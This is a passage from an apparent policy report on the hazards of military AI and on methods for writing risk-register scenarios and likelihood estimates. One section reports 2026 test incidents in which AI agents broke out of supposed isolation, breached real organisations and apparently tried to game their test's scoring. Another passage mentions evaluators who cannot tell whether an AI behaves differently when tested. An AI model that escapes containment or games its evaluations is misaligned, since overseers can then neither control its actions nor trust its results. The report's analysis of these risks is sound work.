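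*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated the disguise with a 3D-printed turtle. The researchers altered the pattern on its shell so that an image classifier labelled it a rifle from most angles, although any person could see it was a turtle. The technique worked in the physical world, but the researchers had detailed knowledge of the classifier, which an enemy may lack.

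People can sometimes evade a military AI system without knowing how it works. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, describes an American test in which engineers spent several days training a robot to detect approaching Marines. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted across the field, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a small tree. All eight succeeded, because the robot had only learned to recognise people walking.

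Garcia makes the general point that a system that performs well in controlled tests may behave unpredictably when an adversary manipulates its inputs. Jamming is routine in modern war, but there is much less public evidence of AI weapons attacking the wrong people because an enemy deceived them, and victims might never learn the cause. This hazard also combines deliberate and accidental harm, since the interference is deliberate but the jammed drone may then hit something that neither side wanted to destroy.

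### Reports of autonomous attacks in Libya and Ukraine

Jamming has given armed forces a strong reason to build autonomous weapons, since an autonomous drone can continue its attack after losing its radio link. In Ukraine, developers have fitted drones with software that takes over for the last part of the flight and steers the drone into a target the pilot has picked on the screen. Kateryna Bondar estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

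These drones are not autonomous weapons in the strict sense, because a person still selects the target. The Ukrainian company Saker, however, told David Hambling that its Scout drone, which could recognise 64 types of Russian military object, had already carried out some attacks without human control (*Ukrainian AI attack drones may be killing without human oversight*, 2023). Saker makes the drone, and the claim could help sell it.

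In an earlier case, a United Nations panel of experts reported in March 2021 that forces allied with Libya's internationally recognised government had pursued retreating fighters in 2020 with drones and other weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2. The panel wrote that the makers or users had programmed such weapons to attack without a data connection to an operator. It did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while operating autonomously, though newspapers presented the episode as the first time a robot had done so. The manufacturer later said that an operator has to choose the target.

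Outsiders may never learn whether either case involved an autonomous attack. The same drone can fly under a pilot's control on one flight and choose its own targets on the next, and the wreckage would look identical. A planner who waits for a confirmed autonomous attack could still be waiting long after such attacks have become common.

### Opposing systems that react to each other

A harmless version of the clash between autonomous vessels happened on Amazon. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers there were offering a textbook about flies for millions of dollars. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the rival's, to be slightly cheaper. The other program set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's, perhaps because that seller didn't own the book and planned to buy a copy if someone ordered it. Each full round of adjustments multiplied the prices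 by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.27

The dearer copy eventually reached more than $23 million.

The same arithmetic could apply to warships. Suppose one side's vessels respond to each hostile act with *a* times as much force, and the other side's respond with *b* times as much. A small incident dies away if *ab* is below 1 and escalates if *ab* is above 1. An engineer who knows only *a* cannot tell which will happen. Real vessels wouldn't follow such a simple rule, but the same uncertainty would remain.

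The standard example of this happening at speed is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones index down by almost 1,000 points within minutes, before it recovered most of the loss. American market regulators reported that prices of a key futures contract began to recover after the exchange's safeguard stopped trading in it for five seconds. Scharre calls the military equivalent a "flash war", but two navies have no equivalent of an exchange with the authority to halt them both.

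Outside war games, nobody has publicly documented a clash that escalated in this way. If a few patrol vessels exchanged fire, governments would probably have hours or days to talk before a wider war began. They are less likely to have that time where missile defences must respond within seconds and each side fears losing its forces if it waits. The hazard is accidental, although both governments would have deployed their systems on purpose.

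### Errors in nuclear warning and command

A false alarm becomes dangerous when leaders believe that missiles are minutes away and that they may lose the ability to retaliate. The best-known case, which did not involve AI, occurred on the night of 26 September 1983, when a new Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty at a warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

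Petrov explained his reasoning to David Hoffman (1999) for the Washington Post article *'I Had a Funny Feeling in My Gut'*. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. How close the world came to war remains uncertain. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and the officers above him might also have waited for radar confirmation. But the alarm came at a very tense time, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner.

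AI could make such an error less likely. A program trained on years of satellite images might recognise the glint of sunlight and alert the duty officer. But it might also remove the evidence that Petrov relied on, which was a mismatch between the satellite and radar data. If software merges the two sources and displays one figure, such as a 96% probability of attack, the officer can't see the mismatch unless the designers decided to show it. A program also has no record of real nuclear attacks to learn from, so its figure would rest on simulations.

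Bad data can enter such systems by accident. In 1979, American warning computers falsely showed a massive Soviet attack because data from an exercise had got into the live system. If an intruder inserted similar data deliberately, the hazard would be mixed rather than accidental.

Maas and colleagues outline six hypothetical ways in which AI used in, around or against nuclear forces could raise the risk of escalation. Garcia argues that AI used against nuclear forces could weaken a state's confidence in its second strike, its ability to retaliate after being attacked. If a rival's software seemed able to find its hidden submarines and mobile launchers, a government might feel pressure to use them early in a crisis. Believing that the software works would be enough to create this pressure, even without a software error.

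### Armed groups with drones

Armed groups have used small drones for about a decade. In October 2016, Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq picked up a booby-trapped Islamic State drone, which exploded and killed two of them. In January 2018, according to Russia's defence ministry, 13 home-made drones attacked a Russian air base and a naval facility in Syria. They used satellite navigation to fly to preset coordinates.

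A group needs trained pilots and working radio links to attack moving targets with ordinary drones. Software that recognises and follows a target could remove the need for both, so a few people could launch dozens of drones at once. The cost of computing hardware, which Maas and colleagues expected to slow adoption by armed forces, would be less of an obstacle for such groups. A program that tracks a vehicle in video is far smaller than the largest AI models, and a group can copy an existing one instead of training its own.

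There is good evidence that armed groups use drones, but little public evidence that they have added software that chooses targets. People disagree mainly about how soon this will happen and whether it would make much difference, since a truck bomb is simpler and carries far more explosive. This hazard is deliberate, so the register's two-year horizon would apply to it.

### AI agents that exceed their instructions

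In 2026, general-purpose AI agents, programs that plan and carry out long tasks on computers, set a new kind of precedent by breaching real organisations during tests. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although the testers believed they had isolated the agents. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic had disclosed the same month that its models breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

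These incidents are good evidence that capable agents sometimes cross boundaries their developers set, and that developers can be wrong about how well they have contained their agents. They are much weaker evidence about weapons, because none of the agents controlled a weapon or worked for an armed force, and the tasks testers gave them already involved attacking computers.

The closest military case would be an agent that an armed force had told to search an enemy's network for weaknesses. The agent might follow a connection into a hospital or a neutral country's power company because that seemed a useful route. The neutral country would find an intrusion from a foreign military and could not easily tell whether an officer had ordered it. The intrusion would look deliberate, so the country might retaliate even though the armed force had not intended it.

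### Slow effects

Secrecy and competition between states can create hazards that have no single moment of failure. Armed forces usually keep their AI secret, so rivals have to guess how good it is. Garcia argues that this secrecy encourages worst-case assumptions and that competition pushes states to deploy systems before testing them enough. Every system in service then becomes somewhat more likely to fail in one of the ways already described.

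Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that the military AI market was worth $6.3 billion in 2020 and would reach $11.6 billion by 2025. They also found that many armed forces lacked clear safety or ethics standards for buying and developing military AI. Rising spending and weak standards are consistent with an arms race, but armed forces also buy software to save money on maintenance. Evidence that a force cut its testing because it feared a rival would be more convincing, but forces rarely publish it.

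Politicians have done little to restrain military AI. More than 50 countries have endorsed an American-led declaration on its responsible use, but the declaration is not binding, and Meyer noted in 2024 that Russia, China and Israel had not signed it.

Autonomous weapons might also make leaders more willing to use force, because they would risk fewer of their own soldiers. But leaders may be less inclined to retaliate when they lose an uncrewed system. After Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump said he had cancelled a retaliatory strike because killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might have decided differently if a pilot had died. Nobody knows whether, over many crises, this restraint would outweigh the greater willingness to use force.

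These slow effects come from many deliberate decisions, though few of the people making those decisions want the overall result. The effects belong with the chronic risks, but an entry for an acute risk could still account for them, for example by assuming that a rushed weapon has had less testing.

### Whether accidents are inevitable

Scharre gives the most developed argument that autonomous weapons will have serious accidents, in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) and later in *Army of None* (2018). He builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* (1984) examined disasters at nuclear plants and in other industries. Perrow argued that accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems where parts interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee and one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in.

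Scharre argues that autonomous weapons run on complicated software and operate among enemies who look for situations its designers failed to test. Human operators also make mistakes, but they usually notice after the first or second. An autonomous weapon may keep repeating a mistake until it runs out of ammunition, and every other weapon with the same software may do the same.

A rough formula captures this:

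wrong attacks = attacks per minute × minutes until someone stops them × number of weapons affected

In a hypothetical case, a shared flaw makes each of 50 drones attack one wrong target a minute, and their commander needs ten minutes to recall them, so they carry out 500 wrong attacks. If a person had to approve each attack and noticed the error after two, the drones would carry out only two. This safeguard fails if the person approves everything without looking, as the officers in the Gaza reports described.

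Some organisations run dangerous technology for decades with very few disasters. The US Navy introduced a strict safety programme for submarines after it lost the *Thresher* in 1963, and it has never lost a submarine certified under that programme. Scharre acknowledges this record but points out that submarine crews practise at sea constantly, in an environment they understand. Major wars are rare, and the enemy changes the conditions on purpose. His argument is therefore strongest for new weapons in a large war and weaker for a ship's gun that crews have tested for years against the same kinds of missile.

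The opposing argument is that people make terrible mistakes too. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was diving towards them. In December 2024 another cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, fired at two American jets over the Red Sea, hitting one and missing the other. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that investigators found the captain had lost his grasp of the situation and his team couldn't help him regain it. In its summary, reproduced by SeaWaves, the Navy blamed poor joint training and a lack of forceful backup from the crew.

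In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that the military had not established the cause, but that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet. If they were right, one or more human pilots shot down more friendly aircraft in one morning than Patriot missile batteries did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

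The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could eventually do better than soldiers in such situations. A robot feels no fear or anger, and it can wait for more information because nobody dies if the enemy destroys it. A more accurate weapon could also use a smaller warhead. These are sound reasons to think autonomy could reduce civilian harm, but evidence of a reduction is scarce and comes mostly from armed forces justifying their own systems. Automation would not necessarily have saved the jets over the Red Sea, because a computer with poor data can make mistakes very quickly. The Patriot's computer misclassified the Tornado because its criteria were too broad.

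Both arguments can be right because one concerns average losses and the other concerns the chance of a very large loss. Suppose a force has 100 batteries, each with a human crew that has a 2% chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft during a war, independently of the others. The force should expect two shootdowns. Now suppose software controls all the batteries instead, and has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that makes every one of them shoot down a friendly aircraft. The expected number falls to one, but the force now has a 1% chance of losing 100 aircraft, which was practically impossible with independent crews. Planners might therefore reject the software, despite its better average, if their priority is avoiding disasters.

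The gap between the two versions would be smaller in practice, because crews who share training and rules are not fully independent, and software rarely fails everywhere at once. For each weapon, the planner should ask how many copies share the same software, how quickly someone can stop them all, and whether anyone has practised doing so.

### The hazard list

The table gives a starting list, before officials apply any test for entry.

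| Hazard | From cause to harm | Best documented event | Main dispute | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the wrong target | An object fits a threat description, identification fails, and the weapon or crew fires too soon | Patriot shootdowns, 2003 | How much automation contributed | Accidental |
| Hasty approval of software's targets | Long target lists lead to brief checks, and errors become strikes | Reports about Lavender in Gaza, 2024 | What the software did and how carefully officers checked it | Mixed |
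| Jamming, deception and corrupted data | An enemy alters signals, objects or data, and the weapon fails or hits something else | Jamming in Ukraine; deception mainly in tests | Whether deceived AI has already caused wrong attacks in combat | Mixed |
| Opposing systems that react to each other | Each automatic response provokes a stronger one | None in war; the 2010 market crash is an analogy | Whether people could intervene in time | Accidental |
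| Error in nuclear warning or command | A false alert reaches leaders who have minutes to decide | Soviet false alarm, 1983, without AI | How close it came to war, and whether AI would help | Accidental, or mixed if an intruder causes it |
| Autonomous drones in the hands of armed groups | Copied software replaces pilots and radio links, which allows larger attacks | Drone attack on Russian bases in Syria, 2018, without AI targeting | How soon groups will add autonomy, and how much it would help them | Deliberate |
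| AI agent that exceeds its instructions | The agent enters a forbidden network, and the victim sees an attack | Breaches during company tests, 2026 | How far the tests resemble military use | Accidental, but may look deliberate |
| Arms racing | Fear of a rival shortens testing, and failures become more likely | Growth in military AI spending | Whether forces have actually cut testing | Mixed and chronic |
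| Lower barriers to using force | Leaders risk fewer soldiers and accept more conflicts | No clear case; the 2019 drone incident points partly the other way | Whether the loss of a machine calms a crisis more than its use provokes one | Mixed and chronic |

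## Writing the scenarios

To turn a hazard such as "attack on the wrong target" into a scenario, a planner has to decide who fires at whom, how long the fighting lasts and how many people it injures.

This example scenario uses three invented countries. Alder and Birch are in a standoff over a strait. Cedar is Alder's ally, and its government keeps the risk register. Alder's autonomous air defence shoots down a Birch jet with people on board, and Birch retaliates.

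Cedar's planner first needs a trigger, the specific thing that starts the event. "The software makes a mistake" is too vague to check. She could write that the jet descends steeply and the software classifies it as a missile, which is close to what happened to the British Tornado in 2003. Then she sets out what each side does next and how quickly. Speed matters because nobody in Cedar can influence the outcome if Birch retaliates within twenty minutes, but Cedar's diplomats have time to try if it waits a day.

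Where a conflict happens and how long it lasts determine what Cedar will run short of. Ten days of fighting beside a shipping lane might use up some of its fuel reserve, while the same fighting in a desert might not affect its fuel. The planner also records who is harmed, including people outside Cedar, even if the scoring method gives them little weight.

Her assumptions are the conditions she takes for granted, for example that nobody uses nuclear weapons and that civilian airports reopen. In the variations, she changes some of those conditions. Finally, she lists what Cedar would have to provide if the event happened, such as evacuation flights or hospital beds. If she can't think of anything, the scenario either is still too vague or doesn't belong in a civil register.

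### The reasonable worst case, and what went wrong before Covid-19

A British planner would start with the reasonable worst-case scenario, which gives every department the same benchmark. The method suits hazards that have a long enough record for planners to know roughly how bad they can get, and whose milder forms need the same resources in smaller amounts.

British pandemic planning didn't meet the second condition. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* lists five major flaws in the country's risk assessments. The first is that officials relied too much on a single scenario, pandemic influenza, and on how likely it was.

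Officials also had a scenario for an outbreak of a new infectious disease, but in the 2019 assessment it involved only 200 deaths, compared with 820,000 for an influenza pandemic. They had based it on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. Their expert advisers had called an event of that size likely, but had said they could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything larger.

Neither scenario covered a new coronavirus that spread worldwide. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry called this omission a "fundamental error", because SARS and a related disease, MERS, had made such an outbreak foreseeable. The Inquiry did not blame officials for including influenza, which experts across the West considered the greatest large-scale health threat.

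Officials also made opposite assumptions about the response in the two scenarios. They left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario because they couldn't predict how well these would work. In the smaller scenario, they assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. A reader of both could conclude that a disease was either small enough to trace or too big to stop. Officials didn't consider a pandemic in which tracing might be a first step towards slowing the spread. They also didn't assess the harm that countermeasures could do, although lockdown later accounted for part of a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020.

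Even the response listed in a register entry could be misleading. Assessments between 2008 and 2019 repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked for it, received only interim plans that two health agencies had written for their own use, and was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed. Cedar's planner should therefore check that someone can produce each plan her entry mentions.

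Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessments from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that several pandemic scenarios would have taken more resources than her unit had. Her objection is reasonable, since a good scenario requires data and a lot of experts' time, but one more scenario would have cost very little compared with the pandemic.

In January 2021 the same unit commissioned an outside review of its method. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which sets out the lessons from that review, recommends writing a range of scenarios for each risk. For a flood, planners might vary the place, depth, duration and knock-on effects, such as power cuts or landslides. The report gives two main reasons. Different versions of an event may need different responses, so planners should question whether a plan for the worst version will cover the others.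 A single scenario can also hide cumulative risk, because each version it leaves out has its own likelihood and impact.

The Royal Academy of Engineering also saw drawbacks to using several scenarios. Readers may assume that one is more probable than the rest, or that the set covers everything that could happen.

The government has adopted part of this advice. Its 2022 assessment included more general scenarios for pandemics and new diseases. Replying to the inquiry, the UK Government (2025) said that departments must now write several varied scenarios, and that the national assessment presents versions of a scenario separately when they need very different plans. It also promised to state the assumptions behind each assessment more clearly. In its response to the inquiry's second report, it said it had drafted, for each catastrophic risk, a document that sets out how officials would organise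 themselves and make decisions.

Ministers kept the reasonable worst case as the benchmark for general capabilities. This is defensible because deciding how many hospital beds to fund requires a single number, which a range of scenarios doesn't provide. The benchmark works less well for military AI, because planners have little past evidence of how bad the worst plausible case would be, and a milder crisis may require entirely different skills.

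### Contrasting futures

Analysts use contrasting futures to consider what sort of world their plans will have to work in. They pick a few large uncertainties and describe a world for each combination that seems plausible. Britain's electricity system operator, for instance, has published four scenarios for the energy system up to 2050, which differ in how fast the country decarbonises and how much society changes. An investment that makes sense in all four is safer than one that pays off in only one.

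The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, applied this method to AI in the UK Government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). Its analysts varied five things: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. Even with just three settings for each, there would be

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

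possible worlds. The analysts held workshops with experts and checked systematically which combinations were plausible. They settled on five worlds for 2030:

- **Unpredictable advanced AI.** In the late 2020s, open-source developers combine existing systems into autonomous agents, some of which hijack data and computing power to finish their tasks.
- **AI disrupts the workforce.** Large companies control capable but fairly narrow systems, which replace many workers in a few sectors.
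- **AI "Wild West".** Many suppliers sell moderately capable systems, and criminals and hostile states misuse them on a large scale.
- **Advanced AI on a knife edge.** A company launches what it calls artificial general intelligence, a system that seems able to do almost any intellectual task. Evaluators can't tell whether it behaves differently when it is being tested.
- **AI disappoints.** Systems still struggle with complex tasks that take many steps, and they usually need close human supervision.

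Some of these assumptions are already out of date, and "AI disappoints" looks the most dated. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 completed a long series of steps that their testers hadn't intended. AI progress could still stall before 2030, but at a higher level than the analysts described.

"Unpredictable advanced AI" was closer on behaviour but wrong about when such systems would appear and who would build them. By 2026, large companies had produced agents that crossed boundaries to complete their tasks. The evaluators' problem in the "knife edge" world has also begun to appear, given METR's view that the Hugging Face agents were mainly trying to get the test's scoring method. It is too early to judge the scenarios about jobs and widespread misuse.

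The analysts left new government action out of all five worlds so that readers could test policies against them. This assumption is also less accurate now, because the European Union's AI law, which was only a proposal in 2023, has since passed. But the law exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so the assumption remains more accurate for weapons than for civilian AI.

None of the five worlds is mainly about armed forces, so Cedar would need to choose its own uncertainties. It might ask whether most countries will let air defences fire without human approval, and whether rivals will keep a working hotline. The possible answers combine to give four futures. If Cedar is buying an air-defence system to use for thirty years, it can check whether each feature would be worth having in all four. A switch that quickly restores human approval would probably pass this test.

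Contrasting futures are useful for planning long-term purchases and for considering chronic risks such as arms racing. They are much less useful to an emergency planner, because a description of the world in 2030 doesn't include details such as who would need an ambulance.

### A step-by-step causal pathway

To prevent an event, planners need to know how each step leads to the next. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps these steps for six risks, from a hazard through an event to a consequence. In the pathway for biological weapons, the hazard is an AI tool that can help design biological agents. Someone with harmful intent uses it to design, produce and release one, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin then looks for places to intervene. For example, developers could limit what the tool can do, and governments could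 prepare to make a pandemic less severe.

The pathway closest to military AI is also the vaguest. A race to develop AI raises tension between countries until a war starts, which Chin writes "could be triggered by any event". This may be realistic, because small incidents can escalate unpredictably, but it gives a planner nothing specific to interrupt. Chin mentions autonomous weapons only briefly, models one scenario for each risk, and doesn't estimate probabilities.

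The method works better for a narrower event. Cedar's planner could break the shootdown into six steps and look for a way to interrupt each one:

1. Alder's commander fears a missile attack and sets a coastal battery to fire automatically. A rule could cancel this setting after a few hours unless a senior officer renews it.
2. Jamming cuts the battery's link to headquarters. The software could go back to requiring human approval whenever the link fails.
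3. A Birch jet descends steeply, and the software classifies it as a missile. Engineers could narrow the description of a missile that the software uses.
4. The battery fires before its operator can react. Engineers could require a second sensor to agree first.
5. Alder's government spends hours working out what happened. The battery could save its data automatically, and a duty officer could have permission to call Birch at once.
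6. Birch's leaders assume that Alder's government ordered the attack, and they retaliate. A hotline and an early admission of error might persuade them to wait.

Some of these measures carry their own risks. If the battery always reverts to human approval when it loses its link, Birch can slow its response by jamming the link just before a real attack. Only Alder can carry out the first four measures, although Cedar can press for them as an ally. Cedar can do more at the last two steps, for example by sharing its own radar data or passing messages between the two governments.

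A causal pathway fits best when analysts understand the mechanism fairly well and can still change it. Its main weakness is that it follows a single line of steps and leaves out the branches. Chin classes geopolitical risk as "non-linear", meaning that feedback and interacting failures can produce the harm. In the strait, Birch might respond to the first shot by moving its air defences forward and setting them to fire automatically, which would create a second place where the same accident could happen.

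### Working back from a bad outcome

A planner can also start with the outcome and work backward. Suppose she writes "Birch's missiles hit a port in Cedar" and asks what must have happened just before. Birch's leaders must have decided that Cedar was taking part in the fighting. One possible reason is that a Cedar warship had been sending radar data to Alder's battery when the battery shot down the jet. This ship isn't in the six-step pathway because it isn't needed to explain the shootdown.

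The Royal Academy of Engineering describes several related techniques. Chemical plant operators assess what could go wrong regardless of the cause, which might be a hurricane or an equipment failure. In "grim storytelling", decision-makers work through a story in which every available option ends badly, then discuss what they could have done differently. Analysts in some industries also draw a "bow tie" diagram, with the event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. They mark preventive measures on the left and emergency measures on the right.

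Working back is most useful when the harm is clear but the causes are secret, numerous or unprecedented. Cedar may know little about Alder's software and almost nothing about Birch's, but it knows what an attack on its port would do.

Imaginative people can connect almost any two events, and each added detail can make a story more convincing while making it less likely to happen exactly as written. The planner should therefore keep what she discovered about the ship's data link but not treat the whole story as a forecast.

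| Method | Starting point | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable worst case | The worst plausible version of an event | Setting a benchmark for beds, staff and supplies | Hides versions that need a different response |
| Contrasting futures | A few large uncertainties | Long-term purchases and chronic risks | Doesn't describe a specific emergency |
| Causal pathway | A hazard whose mechanism analysts understand | Finding ways to prevent an event | Leaves out branches and feedback |
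| Working back | A harm that everyone wants to avoid | Secret, numerous or unprecedented causes | Can make an unlikely story seem convincing |

Cedar can combine these methods. It can use the reasonable worst case as the base version of its entry, write a milder version by asking what would happen if the measures at step five worked, and write a worse one by working back from the attack on the port.

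### An entry for a mistaken shootdown

The base version reads as follows.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | Mistaken shootdown by an ally's autonomous air defence |
| Background | Alder and Birch are in the third week of a standoff over a strait. Alder fears a missile attack and has set a coastal battery to fire automatically. |
| Trigger | A Birch reconnaissance jet with a crew of two descends steeply to get below cloud. Jamming has cut the battery's link to headquarters. Its software classifies the jet as a missile, and the battery fires. |
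| Sequence | Both crew members die. An Alder spokesman says that the jet was attacking, and the government takes nine hours to find out that it wasn't. Birch doesn't believe the correction. The next day it fires missiles at the battery and a nearby air base. Both sides carry out limited strikes until they agree a ceasefire. |
| Place and duration | The strait and the coasts beside it. The fighting lasts ten days, and commercial ships avoid the strait for six weeks. |
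| Who is harmed | About 200 people die, including eight Cedar military personnel at the air base. Some 12,000 Cedar citizens in Alder need help to shelter or leave. Fuel prices rise in Cedar. |
| Assumptions | Nobody uses nuclear weapons. Cedar stays out of the fighting, and Birch doesn't attack it. Alder's main civilian airport reopens after three days. |
| Response | Consular staff, evacuation flights, care for wounded personnel, fuel reserves, and engineers to check Cedar's own batteries, which run the same software |

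In the milder version, the battery saves its data and Alder's defence minister calls Birch within an hour. He admits the mistake, offers to share the radar recording and puts every battery back under human approval. Birch still retaliates, but it announces the strike in advance and destroys an empty radar station. The jet's crew are the only people killed, and the crisis ends in two days.

Cedar doesn't need to evacuate anyone, but Alder asks it to confirm publicly that the shot was an accident. Cedar needs engineers who can interpret radar data in the middle of the night, and a minister who can approve its release. If Cedar confirms Alder's account and it turns out to be wrong, Birch will have good reason to distrust both countries.

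The worse version goes beyond the reasonable worst case. Birch learns that a Cedar warship was sending radar data to the battery and concludes that Cedar helped to shoot down the jet. When Birch retaliates, other Alder batteries with the same software fire automatically at everything that resembles a missile. One hits an airliner with 180 people on board, 70 of them Cedar citizens. Birch then sinks the warship, hits a naval port in Cedar with missiles and launches a cyberattack on Cedar's electricity network. The fighting lasts two months, and Alder's airspace stays closed throughout. Birch puts its nuclear forces on alert but doesn't use them.

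If the register included only the base version, Cedar would put its money towards evacuation flights. These would be unnecessary in the milder crisis and impossible in the worse one, when Cedar would need ships or several weeks of supplies for citizens who couldn't leave. Planners might also overlook the night-time radar analysis, which is cheap and could help prevent the larger crisis.

The single version would hide some of the likelihood as well. If at most one of the three versions can happen in the period the register covers, then

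chance of any version = chance of milder + chance of base + chance of worse

The score for the base version includes only the middle term. If the milder crisis is much more likely than the other two, a minister who looks only at the base score will think Alder's batteries are safer than they are.

The right owner for a register entry may also depend on the version of the scenario. Cedar's foreign ministry could reasonably lead on evacuating citizens, but only the defence ministry could interpret the radar data, and the centre of government would need to coordinate the response to an attack on the port. If the register contains only the base version, the foreign ministry may own the entry for years without asking the defence ministry whether its radar specialists work at night.

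Cedar's response could also do harm. British officials failed to examine the harm their own response to a pandemic could do before Covid-19. After the shootdown, Cedar might require human approval before its own batteries fire until engineers have checked the software. This would make a second accident less likely, but it would slow Cedar's defence against a real missile attack during a dangerous week. The entry should state whether it assumes that human approval is required.

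All three versions have the same cause. A planner could write a fourth in which Birch's enemies feed false data to the battery. The evacuation would be the same, but engineers would have to look for an intruder as well as a software fault. In Britain, this version would also count as a malicious risk, which has the shorter two-year horizon.

Planners could go on adding versions indefinitely, so Hammond's objection about resources still matters. Cedar could write a new version only when it would change what someone has to buy, practise or decide. For example, a closed airport would justify a new version, but having three people on board the jet instead of two would not.

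## Estimating likelihood with little or no record

Once Cedar's planner has written her scenario, she has to estimate how likely it is. She has no past cases to count, because no known war has started with a mistaken shot by an autonomous air-defence battery. She can split the event into steps, borrow figures from similar weapons, study test results or ask experts. Each method can give her a number, but the numbers may differ by a factor of a hundred.

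### Five bands and two procedures

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) scores likelihood from 1 to 5 and matches the scores to a yardstick that British intelligence analysts use to put probabilities into words.

| Score | Chance | Term on the yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Remote chance |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Remote chance |
| 3 | 1–5% | Remote chance |
| 4 | 5–25% | Highly unlikely |
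| 5 | Over 25% | Anything from "unlikely" to "almost certain" |

Each band is about five times as likely as the one below it, which lets officials separate rare events from very rare ones. The top band starts as low as 25% because everything in the assessment is fairly unlikely. At the bottom of the scale, the words are much coarser than the scores. An analyst who writes "remote chance" could mean 0.1% or 4%, a fortyfold difference.

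UK officials estimate likelihood differently for accidents and attacks. For non-malicious risks, the department that owns the risk estimates the chance over five years from data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious risks, according to the UK government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), officials assess the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, then combine the three into a single percentage chance over two years. The published method doesn't give a formula for combining them. The Cabinet Office counted 25,000 pieces of data in the full assessment it finished in autumn 2022.

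The government says that this common scale allows a like-for-like comparison between accidents and attacks. The different time periods make that doubtful. If an event has a constant chance *p* of happening each year, its chance of happening at least once in *n* years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A likelihood of 0.5% a year comes to about 1.0% over two years, just inside band 2, and 2.5% over five years, in band 3. If Alder's battery were as likely to shoot down a jet because of a software fault as because an intruder had fed it false data, the fault would get the higher score only because it is an accident.

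Two risks with the same score can also have different annual likelihoods. If an accident and an attack both have a stated likelihood of 5%, the accident has a chance of about 1.0% a year and the attack about 2.5%. Officials could print an annual figure beside each score, but for an attack it would describe only the present situation, since an attacker's intent can change within months.

It isn't always obvious which label applies. In the register's entry on nuclear miscalculation, a state launches its missiles deliberately, but because of a mistake. The public text doesn't give the period officials used. The 2025 matrix puts this risk in the 5–25% band, while the matrix in the UK government's 2026 guide puts it in the 1–5% band. The guide's summary of recent changes doesn't mention the move. Officials may have had new evidence, but a change of label alone could also have moved the risk, since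 a constant chance of 1.2% a year comes to about 6% over five years and 2.4% over two.

### The shootdown as a chain of steps

When analysts have too few cases to count, they can work out a scenario's probability as a series of conditional probabilities, as the National Academies explain in their 2024 report on nuclear risk. Each one is the chance of a step happening if the earlier steps have already happened. For the shootdown, with the vertical bar meaning "given", the chain is

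P(sustained conflict) = P(wrong attack) × P(retaliation | wrong attack) × P(sustained conflict | retaliation)

All the inputs here are invented. An encounter is a Birch aircraft with people on board flying within range of an Alder battery set to fire automatically. The planner assumes 1,000 encounters in five years and a wrong attack in 1 of every 100,000. She gives Birch a 30% chance of retaliating after a wrong attack, and the retaliation a 10% chance of leading to sustained conflict, such as the ten days of fighting in her base scenario.

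The chance of at least one wrong attack in 1,000 encounters is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.0%. Multiplying this by 30% and then by 10% gives about 0.03%, which is in the lowest band. But nobody has measured the wrong-attack rate, so she also tries two higher ones.

| Wrong-attack rate | Chance of at least one wrong attack in five years | Chance of sustained conflict | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
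| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 0.03% | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.3% | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 1.9% | 3 |

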